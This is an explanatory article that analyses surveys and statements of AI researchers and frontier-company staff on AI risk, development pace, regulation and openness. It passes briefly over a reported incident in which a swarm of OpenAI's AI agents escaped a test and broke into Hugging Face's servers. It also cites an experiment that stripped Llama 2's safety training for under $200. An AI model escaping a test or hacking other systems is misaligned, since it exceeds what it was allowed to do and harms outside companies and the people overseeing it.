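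To get more replies, AI Impacts announced the survey in advance, sent at least four reminders, and offered $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. It had first tested the payment on a small group, who replied at a substantially higher rate than a similar group offered nothing.

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL invited 99,516 researchers who had posted papers on arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. They offered no payment and sent two reminders. They report a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that figure includes everyone who started the survey. The table compares the two surveys stage by stage, with percentages of all invitations sent.

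| Stage | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started | 3,270 (16.3%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished | 2,650 (13.2%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Analyzed | 2,778 (13.8%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

AI Impacts kept partial answers, so it analyzed more people than finished its survey. The UCL team kept only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form, which presumably explains why it dropped 1,058 responses. The team doesn't report how many invitations failed to arrive. Some of its email addresses were probably years out of date, so the response rate among people who received the invitation may have been higher than the overall rate.

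Response rates like these are common in surveys of scientists. Bao and colleagues had a rate of about 8 percent. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26 percent, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10 percent.

The UCL list also included people from well beyond the selective machine learning venues that AI Impacts used. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that AI Impacts had left out the two main AI ethics conferences. The UCL team may also have missed some ethics researchers, because it didn't search arXiv's category for computers and society.

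### How silence can distort a result

Suppose 2,900 of 10,000 AI researchers are worried, meaning they see at least a 10 percent chance that AI causes a disaster as bad as extinction. If 20 percent of the worried researchers answer a survey and 10 percent of the others do, the surveyors will get responses from 580 worried researchers and 710 others. They will report that 45 percent of researchers are worried, when the true share is 29 percent.

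The calculation also works backward. Let p be the share of respondents who are worried, and let k be how many times as likely worried people are to reply. Dividing the worried respondents by k cancels out their extra eagerness, which gives

true share = p / (p + k(1 − p)).

If 45 percent of respondents are worried (p = 0.45) and worried people are twice as likely to reply (k = 2), the true share is 0.45 / (0.45 + 1.10), or 29 percent. If people who aren't worried are twice as likely to reply (k = 0.5), the true share is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.275), or 62 percent.

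The next table applies the formula to 45 percent, near the middle of the range AI Impacts found, and to the 3.4 percent of UCL respondents who named existential risk as their greatest worry.

| How likely worried people are to reply, compared with others | True share if the survey finds 45% | True share if the survey finds 3.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as likely | 21% | 1.2% |
| Twice as likely | 29% | 1.7% |
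| Equally likely | 45% | 3.4% |
| Half as likely | 62% | 6.6% |
| A third as likely | 71% | 9.6% |

Non-response could therefore shift the AI Impacts result substantially in either direction. But even if worried people were three times as likely to reply, about one researcher in five would still see a 10 percent chance of disaster. The UCL figure, the share of researchers whose main worry is existential risk, stays small throughout the table. For the true share to be half, the other researchers would have to be 28 times as likely to answer.

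The response rate does not appear in the formula. A survey with a low rate can be accurate if people ignore it for reasons unrelated to their opinions, such as a full inbox, but it leaves more room for error. If 15 percent of people reply and 45 percent of those are worried, the true share could be anywhere from 7 percent, if none of the others are worried, to 92 percent, if all of them are. With an 80 percent response rate, the range would be 36 to 56 percent.

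### The checks AI Impacts ran

AI Impacts looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't, to see which groups were less likely to respond. It then checked whether respondents from those groups gave different answers.

| Group | How often they took part | How their answers compared |
|---|---|---|
| People in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Same median for extinction or similar disempowerment as academics (5%) |
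| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average | 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, against 58% of everyone |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average | Those who had studied there expected HLMI sooner and gave a higher median risk |

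Correcting for these differences would hardly change the main results, because women made up only about a tenth of each sample, and people in industry and highly cited authors answered much like everyone else.

These checks can't detect differences of opinion within a group. Two professors with the same age and citation count would look identical in public records, even if one answered because she fears AI and the other deleted the email because he thinks such fears are silly. Thomas Dietterich, for example, declined because he objected to the questions. Mitchell ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually respond when strangers email her asking for more work, which has little to do with AI risk.

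The invitation to the Grace survey described it only as being about "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have declined because of the extinction questions unless they recognized the organizers or followed links to earlier surveys. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering any questions. In the worst case, where all of them were unworried, including them would lower a 45 percent share of worried respondents to 38 percent.

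People with a special interest in the subject could have pushed the result up. About 10 percent of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If all of them were worried, leaving them out would lower the result from 45 percent to 39 percent. Also counting the 492 people who left the survey as not worried would lower it to about 32 percent.

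In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined to take part what their reasons were. Only 12 gave one, and two of them mentioned objections to the effects of such research, including the attention it draws to long-term risks. Grace thinks such objections might account for about 10 percent of non-respondents, though she considers even that unlikely. If they did, and if none of the objectors were worried, the 45 percent figure would fall to about 41 percent.

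A milder form of self-selection is still possible. People who are fairly interested in the future of AI, but aren't campaigners, are more likely to spend 16 minutes on a survey about it. About 40 percent of respondents had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of AI, so this group is too large to dismiss. The best evidence against a large effect is that people who had hardly thought about the subject had the same median answer as everyone else.

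One table in the published paper seems to show the opposite, but one of its figures is probably a mistake. In that table, 71 percent of those who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 percent chance, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought little. The 71 percent conflicts with another table, which lists that group's median as 5 percent. If 71 percent of the group had answered above 10 percent, its median would be above 10 percent too.

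The UCL team did not publish a similar comparison of respondents and non-respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in answering their questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly. Because they did not pay respondents, they probably relied more on people's interest in the subject than AI Impacts did.

Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 as a better test. If the extra money brought in many people who would otherwise have ignored the survey, and they gave the same answers as everyone else, she would have good evidence that worried researchers are not much more likely to reply.

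### Whether the sponsor matters

Critics could accuse both teams of finding what they wanted to find. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the AI Impacts survey. Open Philanthropy promotes effective altruism, and Scientific American reported that this connection had led some researchers to suspect that the movement had influenced the extinction questions. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a journalist and communications researcher who has studied effective altruism, told the magazine that some people in AI are uncomfortable with the movement's focus on existential risk.

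Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder. She adds that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 reducing bias and then distort the results. She has also written a detailed case against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct. These are good answers to a charge of deliberate manipulation, but a funder could still have a subtler influence by choosing researchers who already think the subject it cares about deserves a survey.

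O'Donovan and colleagues, the UCL team, write that the science of "AI safety" has put existential and speculative risks ahead of more immediate ones. They call their 3 percent result a "corrective" to this focus, and they decided which answers counted toward the 3 percent. However, both teams have published findings that didn't suit them. The UCL team had expected researchers and the public to differ markedly but reported that they agreed about many harms, and AI Impacts reported that the average probability of an extremely bad outcome had fallen.

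There is little direct evidence on whether a sponsor's name changes the answers. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University, AI Impacts and Yudkowsky's MIRI, and some with no logo. Each combination drew replies from 8 or 9 percent of people before reminders. The affiliations named in the invitation affected the response rate more, but in no consistent direction. The rate was especially high when the invitation named Oxford alone, and especially low when it named Oxford together with its Future of Humanity Institute. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, because she changed other parts of the invitation at the same time.

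The test also measured only how many people replied, not what they said. A MIRI logo could attract worried researchers and put off an equal number of skeptics, changing the results but not the response rate. AI Impacts and UCL could find out by jointly sending one questionnaire under randomly assigned sender names and comparing the answers.

### People the surveys miss

Even studies meant to include a wide range of experts have few participants from frontier AI companies. The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* had 272 participants from 37 countries. They judged severity only for risks within their expertise and could revise their answers over three rounds between September and November 2025.

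The experts rated the top five risks almost equally severe on average, assuming that companies and governments took no new precautions. Dangerous AI capabilities, competitive races, and weapons and cyberattacks each scored 3.49 out of 5, concentration of power scored 3.47, and false information 3.44.

Of the 227 participants who said what kind of organization they worked for, 102 worked at a university and nine (4 percent) at a frontier AI company. Some participants had volunteered through a public form, and the researchers warn that these volunteers may be more concerned about AI than other experts. The ranking is therefore a good summary of what AI risk specialists think, but nine people are too few to show much about opinion inside the companies.

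Another reason author surveys miss company staff is that many of them don't publish. An engineer who keeps a training run going across thousands of chips may never write a paper, and a company may not want to publish its best ideas. The UCL team chose arXiv partly because it is popular with researchers outside universities, but fewer than a quarter of respondents worked in industry or government. O'Donovan and colleagues expect researchers to become harder to reach as companies with an interest in secrecy come to dominate the field.

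Language also excludes people. The UCL survey was offered only in English, to researchers who had published in English. Of the respondents who named the country where they worked, 25 percent were in the United States, 11 percent in the United Kingdom and 8 percent in China, one of the two largest producers of AI research. The Delphi study had 17 participants from Asia, 8 percent of those who gave a region. A researcher who published only in Chinese, or who worked for a Chinese company that published little, had almost no chance of appearing in any of these surveys.

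Their absence seems to matter. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than those educated elsewhere. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent among those educated in Europe or North America. But when respondents were asked about the long-run effects of HLMI, the median probability of extremely bad outcomes was 5 percent in every regional group. The median for extremely good outcomes was 15 percent among those educated in Asia and 10 percent among the others.

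Since people in Asia were less likely to reply, Grace argues that a representative survey would show researchers expecting AI sooner and rating it as more dangerous. This is the opposite of the bias her critics suspect. But "Asia" combines China, India, Japan and many other countries, and the survey groups people by where they studied. Someone who took a first degree in Beijing and now works in California is therefore counted as Asian. Researchers who stayed in China and publish only in Chinese are left out of the survey.

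### What company staff are free to say

Even if a survey reached every employee of a frontier company, they might not say what they think. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticizing the company or revealing that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. OpenAI could also exclude them from the sales where staff could sell their equity for cash. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, refused to sign. After journalists reported the terms, OpenAI promised not to take back anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from their promise of silence.

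Equity can affect what people say even without such terms. An employee whose savings depend on the company's value has a reason not to alarm investors, and may find it easier to believe that the work is going well. The most worried employees may also leave, and a survey of current staff would miss them. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he suspected many of the safety researchers who had resigned from OpenAI shared his belief that the company was close to AGI and not ready for the consequences.

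Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI researchers who wanted to publish work on the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Kokotajlo had already left in protest, so his account may not be typical, but people still at the company had more to lose by confirming or contradicting it.

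OpenAI has fired researchers over their handling of information at least twice. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team. It wasn't clear what they had allegedly leaked.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press article, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

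The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, an evaluation group. OpenAI had brought METR in after a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

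These accounts don't fully contradict each other. A company can have a real rule about confidential information and apply it more strictly to people whose disclosures embarrass it. Without knowing what the three shared, outsiders can't tell whether that happened here.

What the remaining staff believe matters most for surveys. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety. If they are right, employees may now be less willing to answer an outsider's questions, and the worried ones may be the least willing. In that case, k in the formula would be less than one, and a survey would understate concern. The dismissals came after the staff letter of July 2026, so the number of people who signed it is a poor guide to how many would speak publicly now.

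Survey researchers can use a coin toss to protect people who are afraid to answer. Each respondent secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers honestly if it lands tails. Suppose 65 percent of employees say "yes" when asked whether their company is taking unacceptable risks. About 50 points come from the coin, and the other 15 come from the half who answered honestly, so about 30 percent of employees hold that view. An employer who saw one person's "yes" couldn't tell whether it was an opinion or the result of the coin toss. The method needs several hundred respondents to give a reasonably precise result, far more than the nine who took part in the Delphi study.

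## What researchers and company staff want on pace and regulation

People's estimates of AI risk are a poor guide to what they want done about it. A few surveys have asked researchers directly about speed and regulation. In the summer of 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed a public request to the US government.

### How fast AI should develop

| Date | Who answered | Question | Result |
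|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | AI Impacts: authors at leading AI venues | Which speed of progress over five years would be best for humanity's future? | 38.4% faster, 34.7% slower, about 27% the current speed |
| June and July 2024 | UCL: authors with papers on arXiv | Should AI be developed as fast as possible? | About 40% against, 29% for |
| Reported in November 2026 | AI researchers, number not given in Sandle's summary | Wording not given | More than half for slowing or stopping frontier development |

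AI Impacts told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so a slowdown would not give a rival the lead. They still split almost evenly on the preferred speed. About four in five chose the current speed or one step faster or slower. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* points out that the 15.6 percent who wanted "much faster" progress outnumbered those who wanted "much slower" progress by three to one. The article treats these results as evidence on whether AI development needs a pause, but the slowest option offered was "much slower," not a pause.

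The UCL figures, which Tech Brew reported, concern a more extreme idea, developing AI "as fast as possible." Taken literally, that means accepting no delay, even for safety testing. A researcher who wanted progress to be twice as fast, but with a month of tests before each release, should reject it. The 40 percent who rejected it may therefore include people who wanted faster progress than they were getting. Some of the 29 percent who agreed may have taken the phrase loosely and meant only that they were in favor of AI.

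The table is weak evidence that caution grew over time, because its first two rows could also be used to argue the opposite. Between them, the share on the cautious side rises from 34.7 to about 40 percent, while the share on the keenest side nearly doubles, from 15.6 to 29 percent. Researchers could have become more polarized in nine months, but the change of question explains both differences more simply. The two teams also invited different people.

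The newest figure, though the most striking, is the least useful because Sandle's summary doesn't name the survey and "slowing or stopping" combines two very different policies. The total would be the same if 50 percent of respondents wanted to slow down a little and 2 percent wanted to stop, or the reverse. Without the sample and the question wording, the figure can't show how opinion has changed.

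Answers to the AI Impacts question would be hard to compare across years, even if the wording stayed the same, because the "current speed" keeps changing. A researcher who was happy with the speed of 2023 would now choose "slower" if progress has since become much faster, although her preference hasn't changed. A better question would use a fixed measure, such as how many months companies should spend testing a new model before they release it.

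*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October on a poll of US adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center. Of those polled, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the speed was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. The share who said "too fast" is well above the 34.7 percent of researchers who wanted slower progress, but the difference may partly reflect timing rather than a gap between the public and the experts. The poll came three years after the researchers' answers, and followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company. Nobody seems to have asked researchers the same question at the same time.

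### What they would regulate

A direct comparison of experts and the public shows a much smaller gap on regulation. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed a sample of the public and 1,013 AI experts in the United States, whom it found through AI conference programs. It asked both groups whether they were more concerned that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Among the experts, 56 percent chose "not far enough," as did 58 percent of the public.

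This agreement is surprising because the experts were much more hopeful about AI than the public, and people who like a technology might be expected to resent rules on it. In the same report, 56 percent of the experts but only 17 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. At least 12 percent of the experts must have both expected a positive effect and worried about weak regulation, and the true overlap is probably much larger.

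Answers to the Pew question depend on both what people want from the government and what they expect it to do. An expert who wanted only a few light rules and expected none would answer "not far enough," as would one who wanted the government to license every large model but expected it only to require warning labels. The experts answered between August and October 2024, before the presidential election. A year later, an expert might have answered differently because they expected something different from the government, even if their view of the right rules hadn't changed.

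Support for safety research is broader than support for regulation or a slower pace. According to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, the share of respondents who thought society should give AI safety research more priority rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 69 percent in 2022. In 2023 it was 70 percent. The comparison over time is fairer here because AI Impacts kept asking about the same thing, though it invited researchers from a wider range of fields in 2023.

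These results also show that many researchers don't see safety and speed as opposites. If 70 percent wanted more priority for safety research and 65 percent did not want slower progress, at least 35 percent held both views. In the AAAI survey, 70 percent opposed a halt to research on AGI. A researcher could reasonably hope that safety research will make a slowdown unnecessary. But more safety research is also easy to support, because the question leaves out what society would have to give up and researchers seldom object to more research.

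Support is lower for more specific or more demanding measures. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public about AI that could have experiences such as pleasure or pain. Majorities of both groups agreed that developers should already be putting safeguards in place against the risks from such systems. But both were divided over whether anyone should create these systems and what rights or protections the systems should have. More people supported protecting the systems' welfare than opposed it, though support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment.

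A researcher could therefore support regulation when asked about safeguards for people, but oppose it when asked about a ban on building the same machine. The researchers interviewed in 2025 about self-improving AI were similarly selective. Almost all favored measures to make companies more transparent, but they were split over "red lines," which are things the law would forbid AI developers to do. Transparency rules let a company carry on as long as it discloses what it is doing, while a red line could end a project. A poll with questions only about "regulation" would miss this difference.

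### What the company staff asked for

The surveys reached few people at frontier AI companies, so the best evidence about what those people want is a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026. The signers say companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They say society may need "the option to buy time," but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier."

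The signers are asking for the ability to slow AI development if that becomes necessary, not for a pause or a slowdown now. People who want to stop development at once and people who hope it never has to slow could both support that request. Journalists didn't always make this distinction. A CNN story carried by ABC7 New York had the headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, was closer to the text when she wrote that the signers wanted tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary.

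The signers' comments show how much the wording left open, and a survey would probably have put the following three in different categories. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. He also wanted companies to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, agreed with the description of the problem but warned that the effort would work only if it was international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

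The *Pacing the Frontier* list opened with 1,134 names, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). It passed 1,200 the next day and later reached 1,386. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and several of its other founders signed, as did Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI. Sutskever and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, seem to have joined after the first day. A copy of the list from 28 July also includes people who don't build models, among them a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer.

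On that copy, 267 people, or 24 percent, had signed anonymously, giving only their employer's name. Some presumably feared trouble at work, and others may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers. Some of the anonymous signers gave Anthropic as their employer, although its chief executive had signed in his own name.

Of the 1,134 signers, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Google's parent, Alphabet, had about 183,000 employees at the end of 2024 and Meta about 74,000, so roughly one in a thousand employees at each signed. These shares are almost meaningless, because most employees sell advertising, run data centers or do other work that has little to do with frontier models. The share among AI researchers at Google and Meta must have been much higher.

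Anthropic and OpenAI were private companies in July 2026 and did not have to publish such figures. The table shows what the share of signers would be at several illustrative company sizes, which are not estimates.

| Company | Signers | If it had 2,500 employees | If it had 5,000 | If it had 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 21% | 11% | 5% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 13% | 7% | 3% |

Anthropic had 1.6 times as many signers as OpenAI, so a larger share of its staff signed unless it also had at least 1.6 times as many employees. A larger share would fit Anthropic's reputation as the more safety-minded company, but it could also mean that the statement spread faster there, or that more people felt comfortable signing after their chief executive did.

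### What a list of names can't show

A petition counts only the supporters who sign it. An employee who didn't sign may have thought the idea was foolish or too weak, or may have been on vacation. If a company had 5,000 employees and 533 signed, support among its staff could be anywhere from 11 to 100 percent. Surveys have the same problem with people who don't respond, but surveyors know how many people they invited. Nobody has published a count of the employees who read *Pacing the Frontier* and refused to sign.

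The lack of a rival petition is weak evidence that few people disagreed. Companies were already developing AI as fast as they could, so employees who liked things as they were had little reason to organize one. Signing a petition against the statement would also have meant disagreeing in public with some of the most senior people in the field.

Amodei's and Pachocki's signatures make it hard to dismiss the request as the work of a few junior staff who don't understand the business. But they also make employees' signatures less informative, because it takes less courage to agree with a chief executive who has signed than to oppose him. The signers asked something of the US government but did not promise to do anything differently themselves.

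Still, more than a thousand people who build frontier models endorsed a text that calls losing control "a real risk," contrary to the common belief that only outsiders take the idea seriously. They include heads of research at several of the leading companies, who would be subject to any restrictions that followed.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a conditional pledge, in which researchers would promise to make a personal sacrifice to slow research on AI's capabilities if the pledge was triggered. The condition addresses the worry that one person who stops work alone gives up a career and changes nothing. The post argues that even before the pledge took effect, the number of people willing to join would be a stronger statement than an open letter. It also proposes a survey on the circumstances in which researchers would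 act on their concerns. Such a survey could be very useful, since probably far fewer researchers would act themselves than would sign a request for someone else to act.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher who had signed the statement, went further six weeks after it appeared. On 8 September he announced that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of racing toward AI that could improve itself and surpass people.

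Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on the people doing it, though he did not dismiss it as fake. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reports his view that preventing a global race might eventually require extraordinary measures, including a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He also urged other researchers to think twice about their work, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In July he had signed the same text as people who wanted only the option to slow or stop development, so no one could have inferred these views from his signature alone.

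Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity than a signature, because someone who didn't hold the stated belief would be less likely to resign over it. It is also hard to explain as hype. He left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation." This doesn't make him right about the danger, since people also give up money for mistaken beliefs. Neither his resignation nor the fact that thousands stayed shows how many of his colleagues agree with him.

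Some colleagues agreed in public. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads a team testing Anthropic's alignment methods. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, wrote that extinction or a similarly bad outcome could come in the next few years. Outside Anthropic, Paul Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term," according to Chivers' *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

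Marks added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. If he is right, a survey that reached mainly junior staff would underestimate how worried the decision-makers are. But nobody has measured this, and people who work on safety may hear more about their colleagues' fears than others do.

Public disagreement from colleagues is much harder to find. The clearest example is Hubinger, who shared Coxon's fear but disagreed with his statement that neither company was acting responsibly. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was "trying its best." Some people at Anthropic must think the danger is small, but they had little reason to say so that week. If an employee had replied to a post with more than 115 million views by calling its author an alarmist, she would have looked unkind to a departing colleague and might also have seemed to be protecting the value of her own shares.

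### Whether one company should slow down alone

Hubinger and Coxon disagree partly about how free a company is to slow down by itself. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* assume that no company can realistically do so. In September, executives at Anthropic and OpenAI also called for a slower pace across the industry. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, rejects this assumption. He told Reuters that companies were "overplaying the extent to which this is a pure coordination problem" (published in The Jerusalem Post as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). In his view, anyone doing something very dangerous should just slow down.

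Irving was one of several current and former researchers who recorded video statements for Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Another was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high." Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, described the companies as racing each other "kind of blindfolded." So some current employees are willing to criticize the race on camera under their own names. The videos can't show how common such worries are, because Palisade made them to share those worries with the public.

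The case against one company slowing down alone is that competitors would soon take the lead, and the company would lose both its customers and its influence over safety. This is most convincing when rivals are close behind and don't depend on the leader's discoveries. If the leading company is well ahead, or if others mostly copy it, slowing down could give everyone more time. A company can also slow its most dangerous work, such as automating its own research, while still selling its existing models. Two employees with the same fears about AI could therefore both have signed the statement in July and still disagree about what their own company should do.

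## What researchers and companies hold about openness

Views on how fast AI should be developed don't determine views on openness. A company could slow its most dangerous research and still let anyone download its current models, or it could develop AI as fast as possible and share nothing. People also use the word "openness" for at least four different practices.

### Four practices under one word

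A developer can publish the methods it used to build a model, release the code and training data others need to repeat the work, or release the finished model's weights. It can also let outsiders inspect its models and practices, which may not involve releasing anything to the public.

A company can publish how it built a model without releasing the model's weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, an early language model it announced in February 2019 while holding back the full version. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that independent researchers then made their own version, OpenGPT2, using only the company's technical reports. This would be much harder today, because the leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Since even a university that knew exactly how to build one couldn't afford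 to, publishing methods gives away less than it did in 2019 and releasing weights gives away more.

Outsiders who have a model's weights can look for biases, check the developer's claims and do some kinds of research on its inner workings that are impossible through a company's website. But they can't repeat the training without the data and code, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concedes. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* distinguishes open weights from open source, on the grounds that studying a model properly includes studying what went into it.

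A person can favor one of these practices and oppose another without contradiction. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call it irresponsible to release the weights of a model that could create weapons of mass destruction. They also accept that open weights have clear benefits and can help safety research, and they want independent experts to assess suspect models before release. So they most want outside inspection for the models whose weights they might keep closed. Inspection has also caused disputes, such as the one between OpenAI and Tomek Korbak over his dealings with METR.

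Fear of AI doesn't determine a person's view of open weights either, although the stereotypical doomer would favor banning them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay from August 2026, a blogger who takes AI takeover seriously describes himself as neutral. He reasons that if the big companies can't align their own models, the situation is already out of control, whatever hobbyists do with open ones. If the companies can, their models will be about six months ahead of the open ones, which gives people time to prepare. He doubts that open weights can last, but he wouldn't spend political capital on banning them now.

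### What researchers have told surveyors

A 2019 survey of 524 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, gives a baseline. Respondents supported always sharing results and a description of the methods more strongly than always sharing code, data and trained models. A strong majority also thought that research institutions should review work for possible harms before publishing it. Many researchers must therefore have wanted both open science and someone to check for work that should not be shared openly.

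Respondents had high trust in international and scientific organizations to manage AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies or Facebook. Facebook (now Meta) and several Chinese companies later became the best-known sources of open weights. Running a model on one's own computer requires less trust in its developer, because users don't have to send the developer their data, but they still have to trust how the developer trained it.

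Those answers are now seven years old, and what researchers would be sharing has changed. In 2019, few people had to ask what a criminal might do with a trained model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with less than $200 of computing. Closed models have this weakness too, since another team removed one's protections through the customization service its developer sold. But a company can respond by shutting down such a service, which isn't possible once it has released the weights for others to download.

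The 2024 UCL survey came closest to asking about open weights. Most respondents agreed that advanced AI models should be "open-source", and a majority thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities. O'Donovan and colleagues left "open-source" undefined because people disagree about what it means. Respondents who agreed may have wanted companies to release weights, code, data or all three, or may just have disliked corporate secrecy. They may also have been thinking of the models of 2024, and might make an exception for a model that could help design a virus.

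No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked a broad sample of AI researchers directly about releasing weights. Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025), in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, surveyed 2,385 people about whether conferences should publish reviews of papers. Respondents favored openness but worried that a paper's earlier rejection would count against it elsewhere. *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), from the venture capital firm Amplify Partners, covers which models engineers use. It found that open-weight models were popular, though hardly anyone relied on them alone. This doesn't show whether engineers support releasing weights, since an engineer may use an open model because it is cheap and still think its developer was reckless to release it.

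The stereotype that worried researchers oppose open weights and enthusiasts support them is largely untested. The closest thing to a direct test is a poll on the website YouCongress about whether to ban future open-source models that people could use to create weapons of mass destruction. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes AI experts as split on the question. This is the hardest case for openness, so nearly all of them could still support releasing less capable models. A survey to test the stereotype would have to specify the kind of model and what people could already download.

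Researchers have answered a clearer question about whether companies should be allowed to train on any publicly available data. O'Donovan and colleagues found that about a quarter of all respondents to their UCL survey thought companies should be, with no significant difference between industry and universities. Without the "don't know" answers, the figures are about 26 percent of researchers and 27 percent of the UK public. Tech Brew made the groups sound further apart by reporting that 25 percent of respondents in industry held this view, compared with 20 percent of the public, and that academics were closer to the public.

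More than 65 percent of the researchers wanted some restriction on companies' use of people's work, either explicit permission from creators or a way for them to opt out. Most of the researchers also wanted advanced models to be open source, so at least 15 percent must have wanted both.

### What the companies released

Companies' releases are easier to check than researchers' opinions.

| Developer | Weights anyone can download | Weights kept closed | Change of course |
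|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2 (2023) and its successors; Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Muse Spark at its launch | Toward closed in 2025, back toward open in 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-2 (2019); gpt-oss (August 2025) | GPT-4 and its leading models since | Partial opening in 2025 |
| Google | Gemma, a family of smaller models, since 2024 | Gemini | None |
| Anthropic | None of its Claude models | Claude | None |
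| DeepSeek (China) | Its main models, including R1 (January 2025) | None of its main models | None |

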